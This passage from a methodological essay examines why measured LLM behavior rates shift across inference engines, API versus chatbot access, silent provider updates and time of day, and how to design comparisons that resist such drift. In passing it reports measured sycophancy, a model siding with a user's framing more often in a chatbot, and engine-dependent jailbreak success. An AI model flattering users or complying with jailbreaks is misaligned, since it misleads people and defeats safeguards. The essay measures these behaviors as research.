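In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the engine matters when everything else stays fixed. They ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. Every run used temperature 0, 16-bit weights, the same type of GPU and one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batching could explain a difference. They also formatted the prompts themselves so that no engine applied its own template.

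The table gives the accuracy of two of the models, in percent, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math problems.

| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 91.7 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 91.7 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 91.7 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 91.8 |

The DeepSeek model's scores span 16.6 points across engines, while Qwen3 30B's span 0.1, so an engine that barely affects one model's score can badly distort another's.

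Most of the large gaps came from two default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen again. This probably hurts performance in math, where solutions have to repeat numbers. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.9 points below the reference on Ollama, and the same two changes raised its score by 8.3 and 1.7 points, closing the gap. LMDeploy also added the marker for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the score by 4.7 points, to the level of llama.cpp and SGLang.

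The remaining differences came from rounding. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores. Turning off prefix caching, for example, raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points on llama.cpp. The 3.5-point increase is a net gain of seven answers, a typical net change if about 50 answers had flipped between right and wrong at random, since √50 is about 7. Rounding differences between engines thus look much like those from batching, and the test is too small to average them out.

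Default settings are more likely than rounding to bias a measured behavior rate. Rounding effects largely cancel out across scenarios, but a default such as a repetition penalty can shift the results of most scenarios in the same direction, and adding scenarios or runs won't remove that bias. Sampling doesn't remove it either. Pape and colleagues still found substantial differences between engines at temperature 0.7.

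They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine. They traced causes only for the math and science questions, so this gap could come from defaults, rounding or both.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to social bias. They ran three models of about a billion parameters through five frameworks on six benchmarks, two of which measure stereotyping. At temperature 0 with matched settings, bias scores differed from those produced with plain Hugging Face code by an average of 3.7 points for Llama, 0.7 for Qwen and 0.4 for Gemma. Individual answers changed far more often than these averages suggest. In the worst case, the verdict changed for 48%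 of Llama's answers on one bias benchmark.

One of the frameworks, LangChain, used the same copy of the model in memory as the Hugging Face code, so the weights and the arithmetic were identical. It still changed Llama's scores by an average of 4.9 points across the six benchmarks, because it handled the prompts differently. Software that seems only to pass a prompt along can therefore affect scores as much as the engine does.

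Masoudian and colleagues estimate that the framework causes about 39% of the variation researchers would see if they left every setting at its default. They divided the variance between frameworks at temperature 0 with matched settings (0.00074) by the variance between frameworks with default settings (0.00190). They acknowledge that this isn't an exact causal split, and the figure would change with a different choice of frameworks. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens, Hugging Face stopped after 20, and Ollama had no limit. A team that left this setting alone could end up comparing the opening words of an answer from one framework with the full answer from another.

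### The same model through an API and a chatbot

Most experiments send their requests through an API (a programming interface), but many of the conclusions are about products such as ChatGPT. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google systems through both the API and the chat interface, with five runs per question on nine benchmarks. They submitted each question to both interfaces within seconds so that no update could happen in between. Every chat began in a fresh browser with memory and history turned off.

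Average accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbots, and repeated runs of a question agreed slightly more often (96.9% versus 94.8%). The largest gap was in the sycophancy test, which gives the model a post about a personal conflict and a second version with the moral roles reversed. The score depends on how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often in the chatbot than through the API.

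Which of two models scored higher could depend on whether they were tested through the API or in ChatGPT. On a social-bias benchmark, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

To test whether the hidden system prompts that chatbots add to each conversation explain the accuracy gap between chatbots and their APIs, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of these prompts to their API requests. Agreement between runs fell almost to the chatbots' level, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the overall 3.4.) Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and nobody outside the companies can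 confirm that a chatbot and its API use the same weights. Whatever the cause, a team that wants to make claims about chatbot users needs to run its scenarios in the chatbot.

### What providers can change

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts of a hosted model that can change while its name stays the same: the weights, system prompts, document retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. A host can also quantize the weights to save money.

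Some of these changes affect the behaviors that safety researchers measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model was called "GPT-4o" throughout. A study of flattery that started before the update and ended after the reversal would have mixed outputs from two quite different models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt on X on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these and a faulty update for the third.

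Other changes are accidents. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of three faults in September 2025, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.
- A misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
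- A compiler bug disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to an unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing error began on August 5, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and a load-balancing change on August 29 made it much more common. Anthropic opened a public incident only in early September, according to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), so researchers who used Sonnet 4 in August had no warning.

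A fault like this may change a behavior rate only slightly. Suppose the refusal rate is 30% on the correct servers and 40% on the wrong ones. The overall rate is then 30.1% if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and 31.6% if 16% are. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. If every request in a ten-request agent episode had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, 83% of episodes would include at least one misrouted request. If routing were perfectly sticky, all ten requests would go to the wrong servers in 16% of episodes, and the other episodes would be unaffected.

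Exposure also depended on the host. According to the unofficial summary, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and at less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two teams testing Sonnet 4 on the same day through different hosts could have had very different chances of encountering the fault.

In April 2026 Anthropic described three more problems, this time in its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API itself was unaffected:

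- On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour.
- From April 16 to April 20, the system prompt included a line limiting the length of replies. In one evaluation, this line lowered performance by 3%.

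Someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings between March 4 and April 20 could have encountered five different setups under the same model name: medium effort, medium effort with the bug, high effort with the bug, high effort alone, and high effort with the length limit. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and several weeks of testing before release had found nothing wrong with the length limit. An outside team with 40 scenarios would have had little chance of noticing the problems.

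A fault can also make runs fail. A server misconfiguration in January 2026 caused about two hours of elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Retrying failed requests later moves those runs to a different time, while dropping them may remove more runs from one condition than another.

All these accounts come from one company, probably more because it is open about its faults than because it is less reliable. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Other providers may well have had similar faults without describing them.

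### Detecting a change from log probabilities

Silent changes are hard to detect from ordinary answers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function. Its code passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected a change in the provider's infrastructure. That is possible, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and normal sampling could easily produce the same result. Small changes take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a refusal rate from 50% to 52%, a team would need about 9,800 independent runs before the change and as many after.

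Some APIs make this much easier by reporting the probabilities themselves. Along with each token, they return the log probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues compare these values between two periods:

1. Send a fixed prompt, such as the single letter "x", and request one token of output with its log probabilities. Do this N times in each period.
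2. If a token is missing from one response's list, assign it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. This smooths out the small fluctuations from batching and from differences between machines.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
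5. Shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups of N and recalculate S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real value.

For example, suppose the lists contain only two tokens. One token's average rises from −0.69 to −0.60, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 50% to 55%. The other falls from −0.92 to −1.02, or from 40% to 36%. S is the mean of 0.09 and 0.10, or 0.095.

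Shuffling gives a valid p-value only if responses are interchangeable when nothing has changed. If all the responses in one period came from the same machine, the test could flag a difference between machines as an update.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights or deleting some weights. With ten responses per period, S was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The figure was 67% for a method that compares longer sampled answers and 88% for one that repeats 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks with log probabilities would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two methods.

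They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, replacing the p-value with a much stricter rule. They compared two consecutive blocks of 24 responses and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule detects only large shifts.

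The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week experiment. The chance is about 8% on Fireworks, a host with 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect, though a host can still change how the model runs. This is partly because most of the monitoring covered such models, but their rate of change was also higher. The seven providers other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 a year per endpoint, compared with 0.3 for those three.

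These changes remain unconfirmed. One was probably only a change in how tokens were displayed, since the probabilities stayed the same. Two appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so the count includes them twice. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

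For research on refusals, the method's main weakness is its prompt, "x", because a new filter that blocks only harmful requests wouldn't affect the response. A team could use a prompt closer to its own scenarios, but the first token still wouldn't reveal a change that affects only later parts of an answer.

### Detecting a change from text alone

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for the other endpoints that needs only the first token or word of the output. It uses prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Such a prompt can produce different tokens at temperature 0, as with batching. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

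To find these prompts, the researchers send many very short random ones three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then run each kept prompt 50 times as a reference. Later checks need only three runs of each of five prompts. If a prompt normally produces two tokens equally often, three runs will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand.

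Hourly monitoring with this method would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices and would distinguish altered from unaltered models about as well as log probabilities do. The best competing method that used only text cost $67 and was slightly less accurate. A search found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. The method depends on noise in the server, so researchers would probably have to raise the temperature slightly above 0 on a batch-invariant endpoint.

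The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight of them, or 15%. At least one of these changes was real, because the hosting company Together AI reported in its changelog that on January 29, 2026, it began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. An experiment that used this endpoint before and after that date would have switched models without any change to its code.

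The near-ties also give some evidence about differences between hosts. If a prompt was nearly tied on one host, the odds that it was nearly tied on another host of the same model were 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. For two different models, the ratio was 1.07. Identical systems would presumably overlap much more, though three runs per prompt miss many near-ties, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is.

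### How an update becomes a false effect

The earlier example, with all of prompt A's runs on Monday and all of prompt B's on Tuesday, is the extreme case of a more general problem. Suppose an update moves the refusal rate by Δ, and the system prompts themselves have no effect. If a share *a* of prompt A's runs and a share *b* of prompt B's runs take place after the update, the expected difference between the conditions is

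(b − a)Δ.

On the Monday–Tuesday schedule, none of A's runs and all of B's come after the update (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), so the update's full effect is wrongly attributed to the prompt. If 20% of A's runs and 70% of B's come after the update, half of the effect is. If the shares are equal, the false difference is zero.

Adding runs doesn't change the size of the false difference, but it raises the chance of mistaking it for a real effect. The table shows this for an update between the two conditions that raises the rate from 30% to 32%, using the formula for independent runs.

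| Runs per condition | Expected difference | 95% margin of error | Chance of a "significant" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 points | ±8.1 points | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2 points | ±4.1 points | 16% |
| 4,000 | 2 points | ±2.0 points | 49% |
| 16,000 | 2 points | ±1.0 point | 97% |

Because the prompts have no effect, the last column should be 5% in every row. A team with 250 runs per condition would probably report no difference, which is correct, but a team with 16,000 would almost certainly report a false difference, with a narrow interval that makes it look precisely measured.

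The same formula applies to hosts. Suppose a gateway sends 20% of A's runs and 50% of B's to a host where jailbreaks succeed 8.9 percentage points more often, the largest gap between engines that Pape and colleagues found. The false difference is then 0.30 × 8.9, or 2.7 points. Using one host for both conditions removes it. This is harder when comparing two models, because different companies may host them, so the host changes along with the model.

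Running the same share of each condition after an update protects a comparison only if the update affects both conditions equally. Suppose prompts A and B have the same refusal rate until an update adds a filter that reacts to a phrase in B, which raises B's rate by 6 points and leaves A's unchanged. If half of each condition's runs take place after the update, the team will measure an average difference of 3 points, which matches neither the 0-point difference before the update nor the 6-point difference after it.

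### What a pinned snapshot fixes

Many providers offer both a general name, such as gpt-4o, and dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The general name is an alias that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Requesting a snapshot prevents this. A much-cited 2023 study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. Chishti and colleagues present this as a change with no new version, but Chauvin and colleagues (2025) point out that the study explicitly compared two different versions. The drop is therefore a good reason to request a snapshot, but it isn't evidence that the behavior of a given snapshot changes over time.

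Pinning fixes which released model a team requests, but not the system around it or any setting the request leaves at its default. To see how often the system behind a name changes, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request to six model names from March to May 2026. They collected 69,600 readings of OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code in each response that is meant to identify the configuration that produced it. The four dated snapshots among the six names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a snapshot's responses.

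Ristea and Mavroudis seem right to conclude that the codes can't serve as a stable reference, but the model's behavior may have been more stable than the codes. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the codes mean, and many could stand for groups of machines that give practically the same answers. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change. The studies cover different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues' rule would have missed small shifts, but together they suggest that a snapshot's infrastructure changes constantly while its output probabilities seldom change much. OpenAI now lists the field containing the codes as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include it.

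When a company other than the developer hosts a model, the version number in the model's name is a weaker guarantee that requests reach that version, as the redirected Mistral requests show. For agents, pinning the model version doesn't pin the agent software, so a team has to pin the software version separately.

With open weights, a team can keep its own copy of the model, engine and settings. This prevents outside updates during the experiment and lets the team repeat the runs on the same system years later. But the chosen engine may still be unrepresentative. A team that kept a copy of Ollama with its default repetition penalty would reproduce the DeepSeek model's 61.9% on the math problems every time, while most other engines gave about 78%.

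## Time of day and shared shifts between sessions

A provider update usually changes a model's behavior once, but demand for the service rises and falls every day. If the model's behavior followed demand, runs from the same session would share a shift even without an update. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found that request volume was lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. The evidence that models' answers follow a similar cycle is much weaker.

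### One physics question for three months

The main evidence comes from a study by Tschisgale and Wulff that exists in two versions. The first, *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026), gives the figures needed to check the claim.

They asked a fixed GPT-4o snapshot one question about connecting two batteries to two light bulbs. The model judged which of four statements were correct and earned a quarter point for each one it got right. They chose a question of medium difficulty, and the average score was 0.632. A script sent the question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, at temperature 1, and collected 6,930 answers.

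Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores at each time point and applied Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves and measures how much each frequency contributes to the variance (its "power"). They then shuffled the time points 1,000 times and counted a frequency as significant if its power was higher than in 95% of the shuffled series.

Six frequencies passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Their powers add up to 0.00139, or 20.3% of the variance of the ten-run means. Tschisgale and Wulff conclude that a daily rhythm that changes over the week explains about a fifth of the variation and moves the score by up to 14 points out of 100.

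### What independent runs would have produced

The paper does not compare the observed variance with the variance that sampling alone would produce. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If they were independent, the mean of ten would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.00676. The observed standard deviation of the means was 0.0829, which gives a variance of 0.00687. Sampling therefore accounts for about 98% of the variance, leaving about 2% for cycles and everything else.

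Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch. If the cycles had a variance of 0.00139, the standard deviation of the ten-run means should have been about 0.0895. With 693 time points, a value as low as 0.0829 would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

The 20% probably comes from the way the analysis selected its peaks. It tested about 88 frequencies separately at the 5% level, so about four would pass by chance. Six or more would pass in over a quarter of such analyses, even if the frequencies were independent of each other. (They aren't quite. The 7.3-day and 5.5-day peaks are neighbors, and the authors themselves describe them as one broad peak.)

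Pure noise also has some power at every frequency. Under the paper's settings and the scaling implied by its units, noise averages about 1.7% of the variance per frequency. The threshold is roughly 1.8 times that average, so every peak that passes adds at least 3% to the "explained" variance, and four or five chance peaks would add up to about 15%. The six reported peaks are 1.8 to 2.3 times the noise average, and the height of the tallest is not unusual for the maximum across 88 frequencies. The 14-point swing has the same problem, because it is the sum of six waves selected for being large.

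Tschisgale and Wulff can reasonably reply that the peaks appear where their theory predicts. If a weekly cycle modulates a daily one, power should appear at one cycle per day plus or minus one seventh, or at periods of 21 and 28 hours. One peak is at 21.0 hours. But the theory also allows harmonics, so the predicted frequencies include every multiple of one seventh of a cycle per day, and no peak can be far from one of those. The 30.9-hour peak is slightly closer to the next multiple (33.6 hours) than to the 28 hours they assign it to. They explain the 9.6-hour peak by sidebands of the 12-hour harmonic, for which they give periods of 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The correct periods are 12.9 and 11.2 hours, so that explanation fails.

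The missing 24-hour peak is harder to explain. If demand made the model worse every afternoon, but somewhat less at weekends, the 24-hour peak would be taller than its sidebands. The sidebands can appear without the 24-hour peak only if the daily pattern reverses for part of the week.

The averages by day and hour are equally ambiguous. Scores were lower between 21:00 and 03:00 in Germany, which is afternoon and evening on the American East Coast, and this is consistent with heavy demand. But Sunday, when demand is usually lighter, was one of the worst days. The best time was Wednesday at 09:00 and the worst was Tuesday at 03:00. Each of the 56 combinations of weekday and hour averages only about 124 answers, so the best and worst would differ by about 11 points by chance.

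### What the physics data can rule out

The study is still useful, because few others have followed one snapshot so closely for so long. It found no significant trend over the three months. That agrees with the log-probability tracking described earlier, which covered the same snapshot over the same months and detected no change. (The tracking says nothing about daily cycles, because it compared blocks of 24 hourly responses, and a full day averages such a cycle out.)

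A steady daily cycle that moved the score by 2 points in each direction would probably have produced a significant peak at 24 hours. The data are less informative about irregular shifts. After removing sampling noise, the best estimate of the standard deviation between time points is about 1 point, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3 points. Shifts of that size more than doubled the standard error in the earlier example of a team that makes all its runs in one session.

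Tschisgale and Wulff are therefore right that researchers shouldn't assume that a model's performance is stable. They cite an earlier study, led by Tschisgale, in which GPT-4o's scores on selected physics problems differed significantly between two dates six weeks apart. A one-time change could explain the difference just as well as a cycle.

### A larger data set with little sign of a cycle

Wang and colleagues, who compared chatbots with their APIs, also checked whether the time of collection mattered, using 50,173 timestamped calls across seven systems. For each system, they used the question, the benchmark and the access route to predict whether an answer was correct, then added the hour of the day to see how much the prediction improved. The hour explained at most an extra 0.11% of the variance, and the day of the week at most 0.04%.

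Comparing 0.11% with 20% would be misleading because the 20% refers to averages of ten runs. Averaging removes most of the sampling noise, so any shared shift makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. For single runs, the claimed cycles account for about 2% of the variance (0.00139/0.0676).

The 0.11% reported for GPT-5.3 Instant also needs converting, because it is a share of the total variance, most of which lies between questions, and the physics study had only one question. The agreement between the model's repeated runs implies that roughly a quarter of its variance lay within questions, so the hour explained about 0.4% of the within-question variance. A statistical model with 23 extra terms for the hour would explain about that much by chance, even if the hour had no effect. If the hour had a real effect that accounted for 2% of the within-question variance, the reported figure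 would have been around 0.6%, provided each question's runs were spread over the day.

This is decent evidence against a large daily cycle in these seven systems, but it is little evidence about weekly cycles, because each benchmark took between one and eight days per system. The systems also gave the same result on most questions nearly every time, and a small shift in token scores hardly changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. The physics question, with its middling score, was more sensitive to such shifts, as is a borderline request that a model refuses half the time.

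### How demand could affect a score

Tschisgale and Wulff speculate that a busy provider might shorten prompts or send requests to quantized copies of the model. In a September 2025 account of three faults, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This denial covers only deliberate reductions at one company. Larger batches at busy hours are also unlikely to cause time-of-day differences, since batching hardly changes average results.

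Slow responses are a more plausible cause, at least for agents. An agent with a time limit can fail because the server takes too long. *infrastructure noise*, an unofficial copy of an article by Anthropic, mentions anecdotal reports that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times do.

In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), researchers ran GPT-4.1 on the same data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average results were fairly stable. However, those averages include only successful runs, and five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday. The researchers considered this normal fluctuation, which seems fair given the small numbers. But if failures depended on demand, excluding failed runs from the averages would hide that effect.

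### Eight repeats of one experiment

Repeating a whole experiment is a more direct way to look for shared shifts. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Price of an Explanation* with ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles that each require inferring a rule from a few examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to solve each puzzle. A search procedure then altered and combined the programs, sometimes prompting the model for more suggestions. Eight repeats started from the same stored programs and used the same random seed for the search, so only the model's later suggestions could differ.

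The eight runs solved between 63.3 and 68.3 puzzles, with a standard deviation of 1.86. (Some puzzles allow partial credit.) Replicas within a single run varied less, with a standard error of about 0.9. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues subtract one variance from the other to estimate an offset that all replicas in a run share:

√(1.86² − 0.9²) = 1.63.

Averaging three replicas reduces the replica noise but not the offset, so the standard error of the average is √(1.63² + 0.9²/3), or 1.71. Treating the replicas as independent would give 0.9/√3, or 0.52, less than a third of the correct value.

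The subtraction is debatable. If the replicas differ in their search seeds, the 1.86 does not include that noise, because the seed was fixed in all eight runs. The offset would then be the full 1.86.

The paper attributes the offset to randomness in the provider's responses, which could mean that the server was in a better or worse state during some runs but could equally mean ordinary sampling variation. If the replicas in a run reuse the same model responses, they share the same sampling variation, and the offset appears even when the server never changes.

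A server shift would make many puzzles easier or harder together, whereas sampling luck would affect each puzzle separately. Scores varied on 23 of the 120 puzzles. If these varied independently and the model solved each one half the time, the standard deviation of the total would be √(23 × 0.25), or 2.4. If each puzzle's result differed in only one run out of eight, it would be about 1.6. Partial credit would lower both figures somewhat. The observed standard deviation of 1.86 lies between them, so sampling luck alone is enough to explain it, though eight runs are too few to exclude a small shift.

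A second test in the same paper shows more clearly how reusing responses shrinks an error bar. The model wrote two programs per puzzle, and the search continued without it. Four repeats from one stored set of programs had a standard deviation of 0.19 puzzles. When the researchers asked the model for fresh programs three times, the standard deviation was 2.24, and 2.02 with a different prompt. Three draws give only a rough estimate, but the first error bar was clearly about ten times too small. The four repeats measured only the randomness of the search, because the stored programs acted like a response cache. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found this problem themselves and handled it well by comparing their methods on the same sets of programs, so that differences between sets canceled out.

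### Testing for excess variance between sessions

The same comparison works for any experiment spread over several sessions. It asks whether the behavior rate varies more from session to session than independent runs would allow:

1. Run the same scenarios in every session, R times each, with R at least 2.
2. Calculate the behavior rate in each session and the sample variance of those rates, V.
3. Estimate W, the average variance between runs of the same scenario, using only runs from the same session.
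4. Calculate the variance that independent runs predict, E = W/(NR), where N is the number of scenarios.
5. Compare V with E. The difference V − E estimates the variance of the shifts between sessions.

A permutation test shuffles each scenario's runs among the sessions many times and recalculates V after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which V is at least as large as in the real data.

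Step 3 matters because every session uses the same scenarios, so differences between scenarios don't contribute to V. Suppose the team in the running example splits the 1,000 runs of a condition into five sessions, with five runs of each scenario per session. If the runs are independent and W = 0.084, the standard deviation between sessions should be √(0.084/200), or 2.0 points. The usual formula, √(0.30 × 0.70/200), gives 3.2 points. If real shifts between sessions added a standard deviation of 2 points, the observed standard deviation would be about 2.9 points. This is well above the correct prediction but below the usual formula's, so a team using the usual formula would conclude that the sessions were unusually stable.

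The test needs many sessions to detect small shifts. The table uses the same 200 runs per session and treats E as known.

| Sessions | V/E needed for p < 0.05 | Standard deviation of shifts detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 1.4 | 1.6 points |

With five sessions, the team would probably fail to detect shifts between sessions with a standard deviation of 3 points. Those shifts would still contribute 3/√5, or 1.3 points, to the standard error of the overall rate, more than the 0.9 points from run-to-run noise. A non-significant test for session differences therefore doesn't justify leaving them out of the error bar.

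A ratio far below 1 is also a warning, because it suggests that sessions share stored answers or seeds. If a cache keeps answers within a session but is cleared between sessions, W will be zero and the ratio infinite.

The test misses some shifts. A server state that lasts through every session does not show up in V. Shifts that raise refusals in some scenarios and lower them in others cancel in the session rate, so it is worth comparing the variances for each scenario as well. The team also has to know when each run took place, which can't be determined from batch jobs like those of Zhou and colleagues.

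A team that suspects a daily cycle should choose the hours to compare before looking at the data, so that it runs one test instead of 88. It could compare, for example, 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. in the region where most of the provider's customers live.

The most relevant quantity for comparing system prompts is the difference in refusal rate within each session. If every session includes both prompts, in random order, a shift that changes both refusal rates equally cancels out of the difference. If runs are independent and W is the same under both prompts, the difference should have a variance of 2E, or a standard deviation of 2.9 points in the example. A larger spread would mean that the effect of the prompt changes from session to session, or that something other than the prompt differed between the two sets of runs.

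## Arranging the runs to protect a comparison

A team usually can't see or control the state of a server, but it can decide which requests to send and when. A good arrangement of those requests keeps changes on the server from favoring one condition. Each control removes only some faults, so a credible comparison normally needs several.

### Using the same scenarios in both conditions

If a team tests prompt A on one set of 40 scenarios and prompt B on another, one set may contain more requests that the model refuses. Testing both prompts on the same 40 scenarios removes this difference.

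Let d be the true effect in one scenario, meaning its refusal rate under prompt B minus its rate under prompt A, and let D be the variance of d between scenarios. With R independent runs per prompt, each observed rate varies around the true one with variance W/R. The observed difference for a randomly chosen scenario therefore has variance D + 2W/R, and the average over N scenarios has variance

(D + 2W/R)/N.

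Subtracting one prompt's refusal rate from the other's within each scenario removes whatever makes that scenario likely to produce refusals under both prompts, so the between-scenario variance of a single rate no longer appears in the comparison.

Suppose D = 0.02, so the effect has a standard deviation of 14 points across scenarios. With 40 scenarios, 25 runs and W = 0.084, the paired design gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. With two separate scenario sets, the standard error would be 8.0 points, and the team would need almost ten times as many scenarios in each set to match the paired design.

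Miller derives the same gain from pairing as a reduction in variance of 2Cov/N, where Cov is the covariance between the two conditions' true rates across scenarios. If those rates vary equally in both conditions, the fraction of between-scenario variance that pairing removes equals the correlation between the rates. (Miller reports a reduction of one third in a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.) In the running example, D = 0.02 implies a correlation of 0.92, which is plausible for two similar system prompts but optimistic for two different models. With a correlation of 0.5, D would be 0.126 and the standard error 5.8 points.

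### Interleaving the conditions

Using the same scenarios for both prompts does not control for changes over time. Suppose the refusal rate also shifts from session to session with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the team runs prompt A in one session and prompt B in another. The two shifts add 2 × 0.02² to the variance of the difference. If the team runs both prompts in the same session, a shift that affects them equally cancels out.

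| Arrangement | Standard error, 25 runs per scenario | Standard error, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scenarios, no session shifts | 8.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Same scenarios, no session shifts | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same scenarios, one session per condition | 3.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Same scenarios, conditions interleaved | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |

The outcomes would not reveal the problem in the third row. A session shift moves all 40 differences by the same amount, so an error bar calculated from their spread would still be 2.6 points.

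*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compares localized documents with fully English ones in an agent benchmark, but two of its conditions come from batches run at least a day apart from the others. The paper matches conditions by task but acknowledges that this "cannot remove drift common to a period". It suggests that a replication in one period with the order reversed would resolve the problem. Reversing the order cancels a steady trend but may only partly cancel a one-time update. In the order A, B, B, A, an update after the first A affects half of A's runs and all of B's, so half its effect remains in the difference between A and B.

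Random order is safer. If the team shuffles all 2,000 runs and an update raises both refusal rates by 6 points halfway through, the typical false difference between the prompts is about 0.13 points. Running the experiment in short blocks that each contain every scenario under both prompts reduces it further. It also keeps the data balanced if the budget runs out or the endpoint becomes unavailable early.

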